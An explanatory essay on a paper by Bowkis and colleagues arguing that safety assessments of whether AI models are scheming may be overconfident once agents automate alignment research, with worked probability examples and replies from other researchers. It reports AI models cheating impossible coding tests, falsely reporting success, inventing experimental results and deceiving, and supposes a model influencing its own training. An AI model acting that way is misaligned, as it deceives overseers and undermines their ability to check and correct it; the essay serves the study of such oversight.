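An overall safety assessment is a judgement, based on many studies, of how likely a model is to be dangerously misaligned. Bowkis and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment could be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a risk report or one expert's opinion. It has to be calibrated, so if a company made 100 assessments that each gave a 1% risk, about one of those models should turn out to be scheming.

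In the plan the paper examines, each generation of agents helps to assess the next, and people hand over more of the work as the agents improve. A mistake can carry forward, because a misjudged model would help to assess its successor. If each of ten successive assessments had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 40%.

A crisp task, such as calculating a benchmark score, is one where experts can agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, though people may still judge it well, as when they recognise a bus in a photograph. A hard-to-supervise task, in the paper's sense, is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is "systematically flawed". Adding reviewers does little to correct such a flaw, because they all share it.

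Bowkis and colleagues think an overall safety assessment depends on at least two such tasks. One is deciding how much a test result reveals about behaviour that nobody can safely test, and another is combining results that may share the same errors.

### Indirect measures and the people who judge them

Developers can't test a powerful model by giving it a real opportunity to cause a disaster, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on models that researchers trained to misbehave, and tools that read a model's internal activity.

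*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of how little a proxy can prove. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked certain dangerous abilities, and Barrett and colleagues calculated how strongly the test results supported each part of that argument. The results only weakly supported the stronger claims that, in real use, the model would lack expert-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation. This is a single case, but the premise that researchers depend on proxies is the least disputed of the four.

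The evidence that people systematically misjudge proxies is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues point to nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon it. They also cite psychology, where researchers find it hard to test hypotheses conclusively. These examples show that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but not how often alignment researchers misread a test or whether they usually err towards calling a model safe. The misread timing effect in the sycophancy benchmark SycEval is more relevant, but other researchers found that mistake with an ordinary experiment.

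### Why agents' errors might be harder to spot

Human research contains errors too, so much of the argument depends on whether reviewers will miss more errors when agents do the work. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that they will, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The volume of research is the best-supported problem. Agents already produce more than people can read, and reviewers who have to hurry miss more errors. The volume leaves less time to find each error, though it doesn't make any particular error subtler.

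There is also good evidence that different models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection between them.

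AI agents can converge on similar research methods. In the Anthropic study of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. If that approach has a hidden side effect, nearly all of the methods may share it. But human researchers also follow fashions. An AI judge scored the agents' winning sycophancy method 39 for novelty and the human ideas 36.

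Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information might leak in ways that a human reviewer would never check for. But strange mistakes can be easy to notice, like the implausible scores that exposed some of the invented results in *MLR-Bench*.

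Another reason is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones they overlook. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. If training eliminates every kind of error that the reviewers caught, about five obvious and 40 subtle errors remain. Reviewers would then catch only 28% of the errors, down from 55%.

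In this example the number of errors that reviewers miss still falls, from 45 to about 32. Optimisation pressure increases that number only if training also creates new subtle errors, for instance by teaching agents to write more persuasively than their results justify. Bowkis and colleagues offer no experiment that tests this. The closest evidence comes from *Jr. AI Scientist*, where inventing experiments raised the writing agent's review score.

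The remaining reason is that a future method for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might rest on arguments that people can't follow. Nobody can test this on current research, because experts can still understand most of it.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite errors by current models. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. This shows that agents go wrong on hard tasks, but the team accepts that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. None of this evidence directly tests the premise, because it doesn't compare how often reviewers miss errors in agents' research and in similar human research.

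### Learning from failure

Sciences usually recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin, also of the UK AI Security Institute, explains why alignment research may not have this protection. Feedback that is both direct and safe is often hard to get. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does to people, while giving it to patients shows more but could kill them. Developers who want a more productive AI can get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback by checking whether it earns more money. Developers of a superintelligence can't find out whether it is aligned by releasing it, because a misaligned one would cause a catastrophe before they could correct its training.

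Some critics reply that AI developers can learn from each misaligned model, as engineers learn from fallen bridges. For current models, recent experience supports them. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Jan Leike of Anthropic recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on test cases and that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. Later Claude models behaved much better in automated audits, which Leike attributes to fairly simple changes to the training data.

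Leike also calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Lessons from a survivable failure will help with a more capable model only if that model fails in similar ways, and judging whether it will is another task that is hard to supervise. The premise is therefore strong for models that could cause irreversible harm but weak for other models.

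### Ten studies that share an assumption

Even if every study is sound, combining them can lead to a badly wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how language models come to behave as they do. The paper gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate how much this shared reliance matters.

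Suppose each study is a test that a safe model passes 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A pass then favours "safe" by 4 to 1. If the ten tests are independent, the ratios multiply, and ten passes favour "safe" by

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 to 1.

Now suppose all ten tests rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the tests can't tell the two kinds of model apart, and an unsafe model passes as often as a safe one. The calculation has three steps:

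1. A safe model passes all ten tests with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10.7%, whether or not the assumption is true.
2. An unsafe model passes all ten with probability 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.00001% if the assumption is true and 10.7% if it is false. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 1.07%.
3. The evidence therefore favours "safe" by 10.7 ÷ 1.07, or about 10 to 1.

If safe and unsafe seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the model is unsafe is now about 9%, not one in a million. More tests of the same kind hardly help. With *n* tests, the ratio is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 4⁻ⁿ), which can never exceed 10:

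| Tests passed | Ratio if the tests are independent | Ratio if they share the doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 8.8 to 1 |
| 10 | About a million to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 100 | About 10⁶⁰ to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Adding one test that rests on a different assumption, which also has a 10% chance of being false, would raise the ratio from 10 to about 31. Reducing the chance that the shared assumption is false from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 100.

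The answer also depends on what results the tests give when the assumption is false. If each result were then a coin flip, ten passes in a row would be unlikely, so the passes would be evidence that the assumption was true, and the ratio would be about 990 to 1. But if every model passed every test when the assumption was false, the ratio would be only about 2 to 1. A perfect record can therefore be a reason to check whether the tests can fail a model at all.

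*Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that an estimate of a very small risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. The standard example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist put the probability of this below 10⁻⁴⁰. The safety assessment is far more likely than that to contain a mistake, so the chance of a mistake largely determines how high the risk could be.

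### Replies to the argument

A year before the paper appeared, Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* was more hopeful about how well people can judge alignment research. Carlsmith separates work that aims to raise a number, normal science such as biology, and conceptual research such as philosophy. People have a good record of evaluating normal science because they can test its predictions. In conceptual research they can do little except think and argue, and they often never agree. Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. Its experiments are also unusually easy to run, because researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat a test at computer speed.

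This challenges the premise that human judgement is systematically flawed. Carlsmith adds that agents could use empirical work to improve the evaluation of everything else. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, in which experts know the answer and non-experts have to find it.

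Carlsmith's reply works for many individual studies but not for the overall safety assessment. Carlsmith concedes that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and that there might be no second try if the case has a serious flaw. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, also counts designing metrics as conceptual work and says it is often the hardest part of an empirical project.

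Leike mainly challenges the premise about agents' errors. In Leike's view, people only need to build an AI researcher about as good as they are, rather than align a superintelligence themselves, and they will be able to follow its work because alignment is their own field. Leike also thinks agents with poor judgement about what to study can try many things and replicate the most interesting results.

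Replication would expose lucky results, but agents that repeat a study under the same false assumption will get the same misleading answer. Leike also reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though much of its research on scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone) focused on them.

Chen and colleagues avoid human judgement in a different way. They write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This succeeds for the narrow question of whether a method improves the score for a known failure, and the gains on tests that the agents never saw make the answer more convincing. But people still decide what the benchmark measures. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand. They add that benchmarks need adjusting for each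 model as the tasks become too easy.

The benchmark reply also does not rebut the premise about proxies. When the researchers made agents look for more novel methods, the new methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks. But in Petri's simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Two reasonable measures of the same failure can therefore rank methods differently. Cotton-Barratt warns that if developers are better at training aligned models than at measuring alignment, optimising for the best available measures could produce worse models than following their best judgement.

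Some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. A model could pass tests for every known failure and still have an unknown one. In its announcement of the study by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", though it described common failures as measurable.

Other critics accept most of the premises but doubt that overconfidence will follow. They expect people to know that agents' research contains errors and to trust it less, so that millions of papers by agents might change opinions only as much as thousands by people. The main problem would then be slow progress. Careful readers may well respond this way, but how they apply the discount matters. If they treated each of the ten studies as favouring "safe" by 1.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, the total would still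 be about 58 to 1, well above the correct 10 to 1. With 100 studies it would be astronomical. Readers have to discount the related studies as a group, which requires knowing which ones are related.

Engineers who test physical machines make a narrower criticism. They can list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests covered, and keep searching for missing ones. Doing the same for AI models would replace part of a hard-to-supervise judgement with a measurement. It wouldn't establish that the tests are relevant to alignment, or show how to combine results that share an error.

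### Finding shared errors in the records

Provenance records can help with this last problem. If each of ten studies has a complete record, a reader can follow all ten results backwards and see where the paths meet:

| What the studies share | Whether the records reveal it |
|---|---|
| A dataset or scoring script | Yes, because the same hash appears in each record |
| An AI judge | Yes, if the records identify its exact version |
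| A known assumption | Only if somebody lists it as an input to each study |
| Models with similar blind spots | Partly, because the records name the models but not everything in their training data |
| An assumption that nobody has noticed | No |

In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and also ran the monitor that approved the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the first survey of the literature and later served as both the auditor and the judge in Petri. A record of the model names gives readers a reason not to count these models' verdicts as independent, though it doesn't show that the models made the same mistakes.

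Records also help when an assumption fails. Bowkis and colleagues warn that correlations can appear suddenly. For example, if a new model became able to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. A team that had recorded the assumption could find all the affected studies by following the links from it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest turning such links into a probability with Bayesian belief networks, borrowed from safety engineering. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) explains one version. The user assigns a degree of belief to each piece of evidence. For each step in the argument, the user then states whether the claim needs all of its supports or only one, how much it depends on each, and how much doubt would remain if all of them held.

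Suppose the claim "this method makes the model less sycophantic" fails unless the records are accurate and the test is valid. If we are 95% confident in the records and 80% confident in the test, and would still have 5% doubt about the claim if both were sound, our confidence in the claim is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 72%. Perfect records would raise this only to 76%, while a perfect test would raise it to 90%.

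A network can represent an assumption behind ten studies as one point with ten links, but somebody has to know about the assumption and draw the links. Comparing the studies in pairs may not reveal it. If two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the coins match, there are three results. Any two of them are unrelated, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of studies can depend on one another in the same way.

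To simplify the assessment, a team could have an agent pick a few key studies, but the result would then depend on the agent's judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead design a few new studies that capture what the larger collection found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much they had preserved. People would have less to check, but the new studies could still carry over an assumption that ran through the whole collection.

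Banks faced a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Their estimates of how often mortgages would default together relied on data from years when house prices had mostly risen. Someone with complete records could have seen which years the data covered, but would still have had to ask what would happen if prices fell.
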